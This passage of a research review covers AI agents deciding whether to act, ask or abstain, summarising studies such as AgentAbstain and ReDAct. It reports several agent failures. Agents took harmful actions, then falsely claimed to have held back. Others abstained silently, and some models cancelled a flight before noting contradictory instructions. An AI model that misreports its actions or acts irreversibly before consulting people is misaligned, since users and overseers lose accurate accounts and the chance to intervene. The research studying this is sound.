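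Ten models first judged the proposed action in each scenario by choosing to act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. They then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often in the tasks than in its judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed most often with the human annotators when it judged actions, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways (the task prompt didn't show the proposed action or mention permission). A developer who sets a cutoff on a model's judgements still needs to test it on the model's actions.

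The main signal is the model's own choice, but each model judged every scenario five times. Depending on the model, all five choices were the same in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios. Models that varied more between trials also changed their behaviour more when Pochampally presented the same decision in a different format. This is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show whether varied choices on one scenario are a sign that the agent should ask.

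A program, rather than a real user, answered the agents' questions, always with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went on to act after 97.5% of the 120 simple requests for permission but after only a third of the questions about timing, presumably because "yes" doesn't answer "today or tomorrow?" The experiment shows whether an agent can use an approval, but not whether asking prevents errors, because the program approved everything.

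The three student annotators also disagreed about when an agent should ask, and were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When written rules determined the right decision, the three models tested followed them at least 97% of the time. For common actions, such as permanent deletion, a written rule may therefore be more reliable than a cutoff on uncertainty.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task is safe to carry out and the other contains a problem, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the safe tasks and correctly abstained on 59.1% of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. Each model ran each task only once, so the study could not measure disagreement among a model's answers.

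In 17.8% of the runs on tasks with a problem, the agent took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. This is abstention without deferral, because the user doesn't learn that the task needs attention. In another 2.6%, the agent took the harmful action and then claimed to have held back. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after it had appeared in a tool's output. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

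A deferral rule for agents therefore has to apply before each irreversible step, because checking the final message would be too late. A system could sample several proposed actions without carrying any out, and stop if they differ. This would not have prevented the flight's cancellation if every sample had proposed cancelling it first. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and no person received the tasks on which the agents held back.

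### Passing difficult steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies a cutoff before each step, but defers to a larger model instead of a person. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the average likelihood of the words in that action falls below the cutoff, the larger model chooses the action for that step. The researchers set the cutoff using 100 calibration tasks so that the larger model would take about five steps per task. This budgets the use of the larger model but guarantees nothing about errors.

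They chose likelihood after comparing it with other scores on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had marked as right or wrong. Three scores based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. Measures of answer spread did much worse. The number of different meanings among the sampled actions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.55. One likely explanation is that the actions were sampled after the model had finished its reasoning. Sampling the reasoning as well might work better, but would take much more computation.

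The main test used 400 simulated household chores of up to 50 steps. The table shows the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Method | Chores completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 for every step | 78.3% | $45.21 |
| Deferral by likelihood | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Deferral at random | 77.0% | $14.15 |

Deferring about 15% of the steps matched the larger model at roughly a third of the cost. But choosing the steps at random scored only 3.8 points lower. That gap is only slightly larger than the reported standard deviation of the random result (2.6 points), so this pair of models provides weak evidence that choosing by likelihood is better. Piatrashyn and colleagues report an advantage over random deferral for every pair they tested, which strengthens the case somewhat. On a simpler grid puzzle, the same pair solved 95.0% of the tasks when deferring by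 likelihood and 93.0% when deferring at random, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 99.0%.

In the household chores, most deferrals came late in the task, often after the small model had gone wrong. The larger model can read a task's history in seconds, and the longer prompts raised the cost only slightly. A person who took over at step 40 would first have to work out what the agent had done in the first 39 steps, so the savings in the table don't apply to human reviewers.
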